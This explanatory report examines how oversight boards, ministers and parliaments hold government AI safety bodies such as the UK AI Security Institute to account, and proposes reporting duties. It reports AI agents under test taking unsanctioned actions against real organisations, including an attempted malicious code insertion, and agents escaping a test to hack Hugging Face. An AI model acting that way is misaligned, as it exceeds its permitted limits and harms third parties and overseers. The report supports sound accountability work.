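# Oversight boards for publicly funded AI safety bodies: membership, reporting duties, powers and failures

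## What is a publicly funded AI safety body, and what does holding one to account mean?

A publicly funded AI safety body is an organisation that a government pays to test advanced AI models, research their risks, or give grants to people who do. The UK set up the first, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. In July 2026, ministers announced in *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) that it would move from the science ministry to the Cabinet Office. Japan, Canada, India, Australia and several other countries have founded similar institutes. AISI reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Its American counterpart, a unit of the Commerce Department, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to a New York Times article republished by The Indian Express.

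Most of these bodies have little legal power. The Ada Lovelace Institute observed in *Safety first?* (2024) that governments outside the EU and China had avoided binding rules for advanced AI, and that several had founded safety institutes instead. Ministers explicitly limited AISI's role in its founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). AISI was to test advanced systems, do safety research and pass information between governments, companies and the public. It would not regulate, certify any system as safe, or bear responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

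### How AISI tests a model

AISI's testing depends on developers' consent. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan described the work as voluntary collaboration and said AISI had tested more than 30 models. Developers can give extensive access, as OpenAI did when it provided versions of its models with some guardrails removed, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. They can also refuse. In September 2026 AISI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, and ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) relayed reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back further models until US authorities had tested them. By October, Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded to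 reporters, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (2026), that a country relying on someone else's technology cannot assume such access is permanent.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced but kept from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of exercise. In the first, a model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps,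 while the next best model averaged 16.

Testers often have limited time before a model's release. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a pilot scheme for this, in which testers run automated tests first and report within two weeks. If a result is worrying, human experts follow up, which can take several more weeks.

AISI reports what it finds to the developer in private, ideally before release. This is probably how it improves safety most directly. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and the think tank CEPA reports that all had been fixed by release.

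Ministers and officials get the findings too. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written when Beaumont was AISI's director, lists briefings and exercises with national security partners and departments across government. Two days after AISI published its Mythos Preview result, ministers cited the testing in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026), which warned company leaders that AI models were taking over work that once required rare criminal expertise.

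Publication is the last step, and it is partial. According to the trade association techUK (2024), AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes selected results after removing proprietary, sensitive or national security material. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists dozens of posts from 2026 alone, on subjects from cheating by models to the flattery of users. But AISI chooses what to publish, and readers of the list cannot tell what is missing.

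### Funders and regulators' offices

Other safety bodies mainly give out money. One is the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder whose programmes include AI safety research. Its important decisions are who gets grants and for what, so its leaders' outside interests matter a great deal. In 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair. Chi Onwurah, who heads the Commons science committee, objected in the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She wrote that this created a clear conflict of interest at a body investing taxpayers' money in research, much of it related to AI. Clifford resigned from ARIA soon afterwards.

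The EU AI Office is part of a regulator, the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models and can demand information from them and fine them. A company can challenge a fine in court, but it has no comparable way to challenge an AISI test, which has no legal effect.

The categories overlap, because AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme with outside partners. In February 2026 the programme announced 60 funded projects and a total of £27 million. A board overseeing AISI would therefore have to look at its grants as well as its measurements.

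### Why a safety body needs overseeing

The April letter suggests that even an organisation without legal powers needs to be held to account. Companies change their safeguards and ministers issue warnings because of what AISI finds, so a poor test could lead either group to act wrongly or fail to act.

Outsiders can seldom tell a poor test from a good one. Few people outside Anthropic had access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, so few could have repeated AISI's tests. Even AISI's researchers call it an open scientific question how close any test comes to the limit of what a model can do. AISI also holds companies' commercial secrets and information about how to misuse their models. It sensibly protects these by using code names for companies and exercises and letting only named staff see each file, but these precautions also hide mistakes from outsiders.

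A safety body can also do damage itself. In July 2026, AI agents under test at the AI Security Institute (AISI) took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. It admitted in its *Incident Report* (2026) that staff had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited the judgement quickly enough. AISI found no resulting harm, and to its credit it disclosed the incident itself and planned an outside review. But the organisation that had made the mistake also decided whether to disclose it and who would review it.

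### Accountability, step by step

In 2023 ministers wrote of the government's role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". The Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that people use "accountability" for almost anything good in government, from efficiency to fairness, so nobody can establish whether a given organisation is accountable. He proposed a narrower meaning, a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Each of these elements can be applied to the Mythos Preview result.

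The actor is AISI, although many people contributed to the published figures. Different people designed the simulated network, set the computing budget and approved the wording. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can avoid it by holding the whole organisation responsible, or by making the person at the top answer for everyone below.

A forum is a specific person or institution to which the actor owes its account, so the readers of AISI's website do not qualify. Bovens distinguishes political forums (such as parliaments), legal forums (the courts), administrative forums (such as auditors and ombudsmen), professional forums (peers) and social forums (interest groups and citizens). These forums would ask different questions about the same result. An auditor might ask what the ten attempts cost, a fellow scientist whether ten were enough, and a consumer group whether the owners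 of badly defended networks were warned in time. A board of scientists, ethicists and civil society members would combine the professional and social forums, and its members should expect to disagree about what counts as a good answer.

AISI's published explanation was candid and, by ordinary scientific standards, fair about the test's limits. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. But AISI chose to give this explanation, and Bovens requires the actor to be under a formal or informal obligation to give one. An obligation to a board would also cover what AISI left out of the published account and why.

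Questioning lets the forum go beyond what the actor volunteers. For example, it could ask why AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, when performance was still rising at the cap. It could also question the success rate, because three successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate. At the usual 95% confidence level, and if the attempts were independent, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The forum could also ask whether the officials who drafted the letter to businesses knew that the network in the test was undefended.

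Exchanges between Parliament and AISI have already stalled at this step. When asked which companies had given AISI early access to their newest models, Narayan replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested. In September 2026, Liam Byrne complained in a letter to AISI's director, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), that his Commons committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request to meet and was then offered a date when members were away.

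Judgement means that the forum reaches a view, whether approving or critical, and states it. For example, it might find that the Mythos Preview test was sound, or that the evidence did not fully support the headline figures.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last element, the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens argues that without possible consequences the actor is merely providing information and commits itself to nothing, though the forum need never impose any. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone and still obtain redress. Parliament or a minister may act on a forum's findings, and bad publicity can also be a consequence. For AISI, the consequence might be a public correction or an order to repeat the test against a defended network. The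 drawback of this broad reading is that, if embarrassment is enough, any critic with an audience can cause it. The obligation to answer a particular forum then becomes the demanding part of the definition.

Accountability in this sense concerns past conduct, so a board would not have to approve each test before AISI ran it. Bovens still expects it to affect future conduct, since people who know they will be questioned tend to adjust what they do.

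### Transparency, independence and expertise

AISI could publish every transcript of its tests without having to answer to anyone for the results. Bovens treats openness as a precondition for accountability because it gives a forum information, but openness does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine that information. A safety body can also be held to account while publishing very little, since AISI could explain a secret result fully to a board with security clearance.

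Independence concerns who can influence a decision. AISI's researchers argue that outside testers are credible partly because they lack the developers' conflicts of interest. This is true but incomplete, because a tester free of company pressure may also be free of everyone else's scrutiny. The more independent a tester is, the more it matters who checks its work. Its overseers also need to be independent of both the safety body and the companies.

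Expertise helps people ask better questions. Someone who has never designed an experiment may not notice that ten attempts is a small number. But a panel of eminent scientists does not hold AISI to account, even if the panel is right, when AISI can ignore it without giving reasons.

### Governing, advisory and oversight boards

A governing board can demand action. It typically approves the strategy and budget, and it often appoints and dismisses the chief executive. Bovens would call this control, which is broader than accountability because it includes giving orders in advance. Its members share responsibility for what the organisation does, so they are poor judges of it.

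An advisory board gives its views when the organisation asks for them, but it cannot demand anything, and the organisation can ignore its advice. AISI has a board with this title, whose members include the machine learning researcher Yoshua Bengio. Such a board can improve the work considerably, especially if its members are blunt, but Bovens classes advice given before a decision as consultation rather than accountability. He has similar doubts about the public panels that many agencies have set up, which often have no way to pass judgment or impose consequences.

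An oversight board can require a safety body to account for what it has done, ask it further questions and publish a judgement to which the body must respond. The board does not run the body or choose its tests. In this report, "oversight board" means any group that can hold a safety body to account in this way, even if it is called a committee or a council. The term excludes groups that are called oversight boards but only advise.

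Such a board can fail through capture, which means that an overseer serves the interests of a company, a government or a profession instead of the public. Capture does not require bribery, and members may believe they are still impartial. A conflict of interest like Clifford's raises the risk of capture but does not prove it has happened.

Box-ticking is oversight that completes its procedures without affecting what the body it oversees does. The board meets, reads its papers and issues an annual report, but the safety body runs the same tests and withholds the same findings as it would without a board. Even members with no conflicts of interest can end up doing this.

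## Who oversees these bodies today?

AISI answers to ministers, who answer to Parliament. It has also had an advisory board since 2023, but outsiders know little about what the board has done. In the EU and the US, the law gives outside experts a role, though mainly an advisory one.

### AISI's place in government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is an office inside a government department and has no separate legal existence. Rost notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) that ministers set it up without an Act of Parliament. Its page on the government website lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates government. The UK government broke up AISI's previous host, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in a reorganisation in July 2026, but AISI's own website still listed that department as its home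 in late November.

Because AISI has no law of its own, ministers can rename it, redirect it or move it without a vote, and they did all three between February 2025 and July 2026. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, reported that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing by setting out its role in an Act of Parliament. They called this critical to its long-term power and independence. Eight months later, an MP asked whether the government still intended to give AISI statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark avoided the question, replying in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems where people use them.

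The formal chain of responsibility dates from 2023, when AISI was still called the Frontier AI Taskforce. The Taskforce said it would follow the same rules as the rest of government (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The department's most senior civil servant was its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. Ministers answered to Parliament for the Taskforce's work, and the Treasury's usual spending controls applied. The chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary. The equivalent people in the Cabinet Office have presumably taken over these duties.

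This chain formally meets every part of Bovens' definition, since a minister can question AISI's director and order a change. But ministers set AISI's goals, so most of this is control in Bovens' sense, and it happens in private. Ministers also have a stake in the results. They had little reason to look for flaws in the Mythos Preview test after citing it in a letter to businesses.

The people who oversee AISI have often also been responsible for promoting AI. According to the UK government's *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, one civil servant in AISI's former department oversaw both "AI opportunities" and AISI. That civil servant, Oliver Ilott, was AISI's founding director, so he was supervising work he had started. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for AISI, the government's AI strategy and getting the civil service to use AI. A minister who hears of an alarming weakness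 in a model may therefore also have the job of persuading officials to use that model, though none of this is evidence that anyone has pressed AISI to soften a finding.

AISI's leaders are also insiders. In August 2026 it appointed as director Henry de Zoete, who had advised the government on AI and, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), had played a key part in establishing the institute. Hogarth has chaired it since the Taskforce began. The last term listed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* ended in December 2025, but AISI still named him as chair in November 2026, so ministers have probably renewed it. The vice-chair, Jade Leung, was AISI's chief technology officer until September 2026. She also advises the AI Taskforce, a new Cabinet Office unit that runs the government's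 AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

A director, chair and vice-chair who all helped build an organisation should know it well, which helps them run it, but they would find it much harder to judge whether its founding assumptions were right. The titles of chair and vice-chair suggest that AISI has a governing board, but its website lists no other board members.

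### The advisory board

The Taskforce announced its advisory board in September 2023 with seven initial members:

| Member | Position in September 2023 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal | Machine learning |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | AI alignment, the study of how to make models behave as intended |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency | National security |
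| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser | National security |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | National security and technology investment |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | Medicine |
| Matt Clifford (vice-chair) | Chair of ARIA and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit | Technology investment and government |

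Four of the seven members held government posts or appointments. None came from an ethics institute, a consumer group or a civil liberties organisation, although Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor, was there to speak about using AI in front-line work. The Taskforce said it would add more members. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* later described the board as a mix of national security, technical and other specialists, and named only Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins.

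This was a sensible group to advise a new testing team, because the team needed to know what threats worried the intelligence agencies and needed researchers who understood the models. But some members would have been too close to the work to oversee it. Staff moved between GCHQ and AISI. Adam Beaumont, who directed AISI until August 2026, had been GCHQ's AI chief, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and he returned to the agency afterwards. The Taskforce also announced a partnership with ARC Evals, which tested models for dangerous abilities and was then still part of the organisation Christiano had co-founded. If a board had had to judge AISI's choice of partners, he would have needed to withdraw from that discussion.

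It is hard to say what the board did. In October 2023, an MP asked the government for the terms of reference of the Taskforce and of the AI Council, an older group of outside advisers that ministers had just closed. Scully (2023), in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, answered that members of the AI Council had served for up to three years, but gave no terms for the Taskforce. The advisory board's terms, minutes and advice do not appear to be public. AISI's website did not mention the board in November 2026, though the board may still be meeting.

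Without terms of reference, outsiders cannot tell which test results or internal papers the members had a right to see. They also cannot tell whether the members ever gave unwelcome advice or whether AISI ever rejected any. Bengio, for example, has strong public views on AI risk and may well have been a tough critic in private, but private criticism can do little to make AISI accountable to anyone else.

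Other British advisory groups have been more open. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that advised on the ethics of data and AI, had a board whose members were appointed through the standard public appointments process. One member told The Record that the board kept minutes and worked transparently. In 2023 the government replaced the board with a pool of experts whom officials could contact about particular projects. Scully described a similar plan for the members of the AI Council. A pool makes it easier to find the right specialist, but it also lets officials choose whom to consult and on what, so they can avoid a persistent critic without dismissing anyone.

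Secrecy does not fully explain the lack of published records. The Ministry of Defence has had an AI ethics panel since 2021, with members from the armed forces, universities, industry and civil society, and it publishes the panel's membership, terms of reference and minutes. This panel is not an oversight board either, since a top ministry official chairs it and it cannot make decisions. Even so, if a defence ministry can publish minutes about military AI, AISI could probably publish some version of its board's minutes.

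### The change of remit in 2025

The clearest test of these arrangements came in February 2025, when the government changed what AISI was for. Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister who founded it, had said it would examine all the risks of AI, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. On 14 February the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced a new name and remit at the Munich Security Conference. AISI would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

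Kyle maintained that AISI's work "won't change", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, but critics disagreed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, said he was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope. He said it was unclear whether anyone else would take over the work. He pointed to scandals over biased AI systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, said the decision downgraded ethical considerations. He feared that it would leave the largest internet platforms to decide which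 data should train AI models.

Ten days after the speech, Kyle (2025) explained himself in a letter to Chi Onwurah at the Commons science committee. He argued that AI's national security capabilities had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

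There is a good case for some specialisation. Testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons requires security-cleared staff and, ideally, access before release, whereas a university team can test a deployed recruitment tool for bias without either. But Kyle's answer to the critics relied on his department continuing the work on bias. The government announced 17 months later that it would break up that department, so whether the work continues now depends on the ministries that inherited the programmes.

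AISI's focus also narrowed less than its new name suggested. Its current list of research areas includes society's resilience as AI spreads and the use of AI to influence people's views, but not bias.

For accountability, how ministers made this decision matters as much as whether it was right. Kyle gave his reasons in a letter to a parliamentary committee and promised to keep both Houses informed, but he did so after announcing the change. He was explaining a minister's decision, so the letter did not include what AISI's scientists thought about losing part of their subject. If the advisory board discussed the change, it did so in private. An oversight board could have asked which projects would stop and who would continue them, and then published the answers. It could not have overruled Kyle, because a government is entitled to set priorities for an organisation it funds.

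### What Parliament can find out

Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that investigate government, are the closest thing AISI has to a public forum. They can question witnesses in public and publish critical findings, but they usually scrutinise AISI through ministers. By long-standing convention, civil servants speak to committees on behalf of their minister, which limits how candid AISI's director could be about a disagreement with the government.

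In 2026, for example, the Business and Trade Committee had difficulty arranging a meeting with AISI. The committee was studying the effects of AI on business and jobs, and Narayan gave evidence in person on 8 July (transcript, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). That month the committee also asked to meet AISI itself, but the request went unconfirmed for almost two months. On 7 September Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to de Zoete that the committee needed the meeting to complete its evidence, and that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. He asked for a date in a week when Parliament was sitting and for a reply by 15 September, and he copied the letter to Narayan.

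The delay may have an innocent explanation, since in those two months the government announced the break-up of AISI's department and AISI changed its director. But a committee with a formal inquiry under way had to complain publicly to arrange a meeting. A community group with a question about AISI's work would have had even less influence.

MPs also struggle to learn what they should be asking about. In January 2026, Narayan was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had matched the early access that Google gave AISI to Gemini 3, and he declined to give a running commentary. In September, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that a developer had withheld from AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. The Indian Express reported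 that AISI acknowledged the refusal in a letter that became public that month.

The government disclosed one refusal and had earlier declined to answer a general question about access. Some discretion may be justified, since a developer might cooperate less if every negotiation became public. But AISI needs access to do its main job, and Parliament has no assurance that it will be told when AISI loses that access.

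The reorganisation has complicated oversight further because most select committees follow a particular department. AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, but the two committees that have recently pursued AI safety are those for science and for business. In September 2026 Onwurah's committee was asking Narayan about a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The House of Commons letter includes questions about what incident reporting the government requires and whether the minister considers it adequate. These questions are useful, but AISI is only one of the committee's subjects, and its members have many other duties.

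AISI also communicates directly with the Prime Minister. On 29 November 2026 it sent Andy Burnham a four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026), which Downing Street published the next day. Publishing such letters lets MPs see what AISI is telling the government. Requiring AISI to publish its warnings, whether or not ministers welcomed them, would do more for accountability.

### Is AISI's accountability "adequate"?

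In April 2026 Tony Rost, who directs the Superintelligence Governance Institute in the US, compared six ways of governing AI, grading them strong, adequate, strained or failing. To grade accountability, he condensed Bovens' definition into three conditions: information, debate and judgement. He rated AISI "adequate", meaning that all three conditions are present, with gaps that leave their core function intact.

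Rost's reasons are that AISI publishes evaluation reports and a report on trends in advanced AI, shares its testing software with the public, and faces scrutiny from the Commons science committee. His reservations are that the UK has no effective system for reporting AI incidents, and that no rule requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses AISI access. He says the arrangement assumes cooperation and makes no provision for an adversarial situation. He gave AISI a worse grade, "failing", on whether it can correct or stop an unsafe model, because it has no power to compel developers.

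The "adequate" rating is probably too generous for AISI's accountability. Under Rost's own criteria, an arrangement is "strained" if information depends on self-reporting or there is no structured forum for debate. AISI decides what to publish about its own tests, and the Business and Trade Committee's experience suggests the forum for debate is unreliable. Rost also gives no example of a forum imposing a consequence on AISI.

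Another difficulty is that Rost was grading a whole system of governance, in which AISI is partly the overseer. Incident reporting and refusals of access are better evidence of whether companies answer to the government than of whether AISI answers to anyone. Rost made all the ratings himself and says another analyst could reasonably disagree, particularly near the boundary between adequate and strained. It might be more useful to judge each condition separately. AISI provides a fair amount of information, but debate about its work is patchy, and there is little public evidence of judgement or consequences.

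### The European Union's two expert groups

By contrast, the EU's AI Act of 2024 provides for outside experts through an advisory forum (Article 67) and a scientific panel (Article 68). The European Commission, the AI Office's parent body, selects the experts for both.

The advisory forum's members must represent industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Members serve for two years, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of four. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and three European standards bodies. The forum elects two co-chairs, meets at least twice a year and must publish an annual report on its activities. It prepares opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, a group of representatives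 from the member states.

The scientific panel consists of experts who serve as individuals, and the Commission's 2025 rules allow up to 60 of them. Each must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models and must publish a declaration of interests. Members may not take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must manage possible conflicts of interest. Among other tasks, they help the AI Office develop tests and advise it on which models pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

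Unlike AISI's advisory board, the panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must give reasons. The AI Office may then investigate, for example by requesting documents from the developer or evaluating the model.

These rules are stronger than the British ones in several ways. Anyone can read what the groups are for, how long forum members serve and what interests the panel's experts have declared. But the panel's alerts concern companies' models, not the AI Office's conduct. If the AI Office tested a model badly or ignored an alert, the Act would not require it to explain itself to the panel, and neither group could impose consequences. The forum could use its annual report on its own activities to complain that the Commission had disregarded its advice, but the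 Commission would not have to reply.

The AI Office is accountable through the Commission, which answers to the European Parliament and is subject to the EU's courts, auditors and ombudsman. It is too early to judge the expert groups by their results. Rost found in early 2026 that most of the new bodies under the AI Act were not yet operational. He rated overall accountability under the Act "strained", mainly because it relies on companies to assess themselves and because member states had been slow to appoint enforcement authorities.

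### The American chain of command

The US centre sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed twice as the politics around it changed, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its head answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the President through the Commerce Secretary. Congress controls the budget and can call officials to testify.

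Congress requires the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a long-standing group of outside reviewers, to review NIST's general policy, organisation, budget and programmes. The committee's annual report goes to the Commerce Secretary, who must pass it to Congress. This is closer to real accountability than anything AISI's advisory board has visibly done, because the committee examines what NIST is doing and its findings reach Congress, which can act on them.

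The committee has weaknesses as an overseer of AI testing, though. The director of NIST appoints its members, so the head of the agency chooses the people who review it. The law also requires most members to come from American industry. That made sense for an agency that writes measurement standards for manufacturers, but it is awkward when the agency tests the products of a few very powerful companies. The committee may also give the US centre little attention, because it has no specific duty to examine the centre, whose budget is a tiny part of NIST's total of more than $1 billion.

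The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created in a 2020 law, has a broader remit and is further from the US centre's daily work. The Commerce Secretary appoints its members, who advise the President on national AI policy. They could recommend changes to the centre, but the law does not make the centre answer to them.

### Other countries

Other governments have placed their institutes in a variety of organisations, some further from ministers than AISI is.

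| Country | Year founded or announced | Host at the start | Government link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 2024 | The federal industry department | Part of the department |
| Japan | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | An agency under the economy ministry |
| South Korea | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | A state-funded laboratory under the science ministry |
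| Singapore | 2024 | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | A university centre with government funding |
| India | 2025 | A network of universities and other partners | A programme of the electronics and IT ministry |
| Australia | 2025 | The federal industry department | Part of the department |

A university or research laboratory may give its scientists more freedom to publish than a ministry would. It also has its own management and peer review. But an institute based there still needs someone outside it to check its tests. If the government remains its main funder, its scientists may also worry about the next grant.

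The institutes could do some of this for each other. In May 2026 the UK and Australia agreed that their institutes would share research findings, develop best practice in testing and possibly exchange staff, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Australian scientists who know AISI's methods would be well placed to repeat one of its tests and report any difference in the results. They would be what Bovens calls a professional forum, and would understand the work better than most MPs. However, the agreement is about cooperation, and the announcement does not mention either institute reviewing the other. Scientists who depend on a partner for information and joint projects may also be reluctant to criticise it in public.

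## What should a safety body have to report, and when?

In February 2025 Kyle promised to update both Houses of Parliament on AISI's work "as it progresses". Nobody can show that a minister has broken a promise like this, because it has no deadline and no required contents. A reporting duty specifies what information a safety body must give, to whom and by when.

A safety body should submit some reports on a fixed date, even if nothing has happened, so that readers can compare one year with the next. It should submit others after specific events, because someone has to make a decision before the next regular report is due.

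AISI's results show why a safety body needs both. In December 2025 its first Frontier AI Trends Report estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement by the science ministry, DSIT. By April 2026 AISI had cut its estimate to four months, according to the UK government's open letter to businesses. Models' abilities on this kind of measure would grow almost threefold in a year at the old rate and eightfold at the new one. A company that waited for the next yearly report would have badly underestimated the threat.

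### Regular reports

The trends report covers models, so an oversight board would need regular information on five other subjects to judge AISI itself. The intervals in this table are suggestions, not existing law.

| Subject | Contents | Recipient and deadline | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Spending by programme, including grants | Board, Parliament and public, within three months of the year's end | Next year's budget |
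| Staff | Posts filled and vacant, and moves to and from AI companies | Board every six months; totals to the public yearly | Whether the body can carry out its plans |
| Priorities | Planned work, and work the body has dropped, with reasons | Board, Parliament and public, before the year starts | Whether to change the plan |
| Tests | Every test started, and what became of it | Board every three months; totals to the public yearly | Which tests to examine closely |
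| Advice | Each piece of formal advice, who received it and what they did | Board every three months; a summary to the public yearly | Whether to ask ministers why they rejected it |

The list of tests should include every test the body starts. If the list includes only finished tests, the body can abandon an awkward one without the list showing it. Similarly, the list of priorities should include work the body has dropped, such as any projects on bias that AISI ended in 2025.

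Advice is the hardest thing to make a safety body report, because officials tend to advise more frankly in private. In an unusually open letter in November 2026, AISI warned Prime Minister Burnham that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham answered with plans for an international agreement and a new Cabinet committee on AI, so readers can compare the advice with the response. But AISI published the letter because Burnham asked it to, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* shows, and a prime minister who disliked the advice could have chosen not to ask.

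A reasonable compromise is to publish the subject, date and outcome of each piece of advice, but keep the text private for a few years. The public would then know, for example, that a safety body recommended compulsory testing in March and the minister rejected the idea in May. The outcome is the most useful part, because a safety body can give good advice for years without anyone acting on it.

### Reports triggered by events

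The deadlines for these reports are also suggestions, and they should be short only where someone needs to act quickly.

| Event | First report | Wider report | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious finding about a model | Developer and minister within 24 hours; board within a week | Public once the developer has fixed the problem, or after 90 days | Whether to delay a release or warn the public |
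| Security breach, or harm caused by a test | People affected and board chair within 24 hours | Public within two weeks | Whether to suspend similar tests |
| Refused, late or reduced access | Board within five working days | Parliament and public when the model is released | Whether voluntary access is enough |
| Outside pressure to change a result | Board chair within two working days | Public, alongside the result | Whether to investigate |
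| Departure from the body's own procedure | Board within five working days | Yearly total to the public | Whether to accept the exception |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) handled its July 2026 incident, in which AI agents under test attacked real people and organisations, about as quickly as this table would require. It detected the problem on 28 July and ended the tests within an hour. It told GitHub, the software platform where the agents had been active, before it published anything. The incident was public by 6 August, when *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported it. A formal duty would not have made the response much faster, but it would have required follow-up. AISI said in August that it was checking past tests for similar behaviour and was still agreeing the scope of an outside review with METR, an independent organisation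 that evaluates AI models. A board could have set a deadline for the results of both.

The incident also exposes a gap in the table. AISI had followed its own procedure, since open internet access was standard in this kind of cyber test, although it used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. A report triggered by broken rules would therefore have missed the problem, which was an outdated rule. The quarterly report on tests should also list the risks the body has knowingly accepted and the date each was last reviewed. With that list, a board member might have asked why the cyber tests were different.

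Pressure to change a result is hard to define, because a developer who sees a draft may point out a real mistake, which the testers should correct. If every such comment went to the board as pressure, the board would soon stop reading them. The body would do better to record all requested changes and alert the board chair only when someone wants a different result without offering evidence, or links the request to future access, funding or somebody's job. The request could come from a minister or from the body's own director, so staff need a way to reach the chair directly.

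### What three American drafts would require

Congress has not yet written the US centre into law, but members proposed three texts in 2026 that would do so. The narrowest is the 16 June draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a much longer discussion draft that also covers AI companies. A bipartisan group introduced the third, the US Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), as S. 3952.

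| Clause | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly report | Commerce Secretary reports to the House science and Senate commerce committees | The centre's director reports to the same committees | The director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, reports to the same committees, but only on what a consortium of outsiders contributed |
| Publishing test results | Optional | No clause on the centre's own tests; periodic summaries of company audits | Optional, for aggregated and anonymised information |
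| Company information | No release without the company's consent | No release without the company's consent | Only the company and the centre may see what the company calls confidential |
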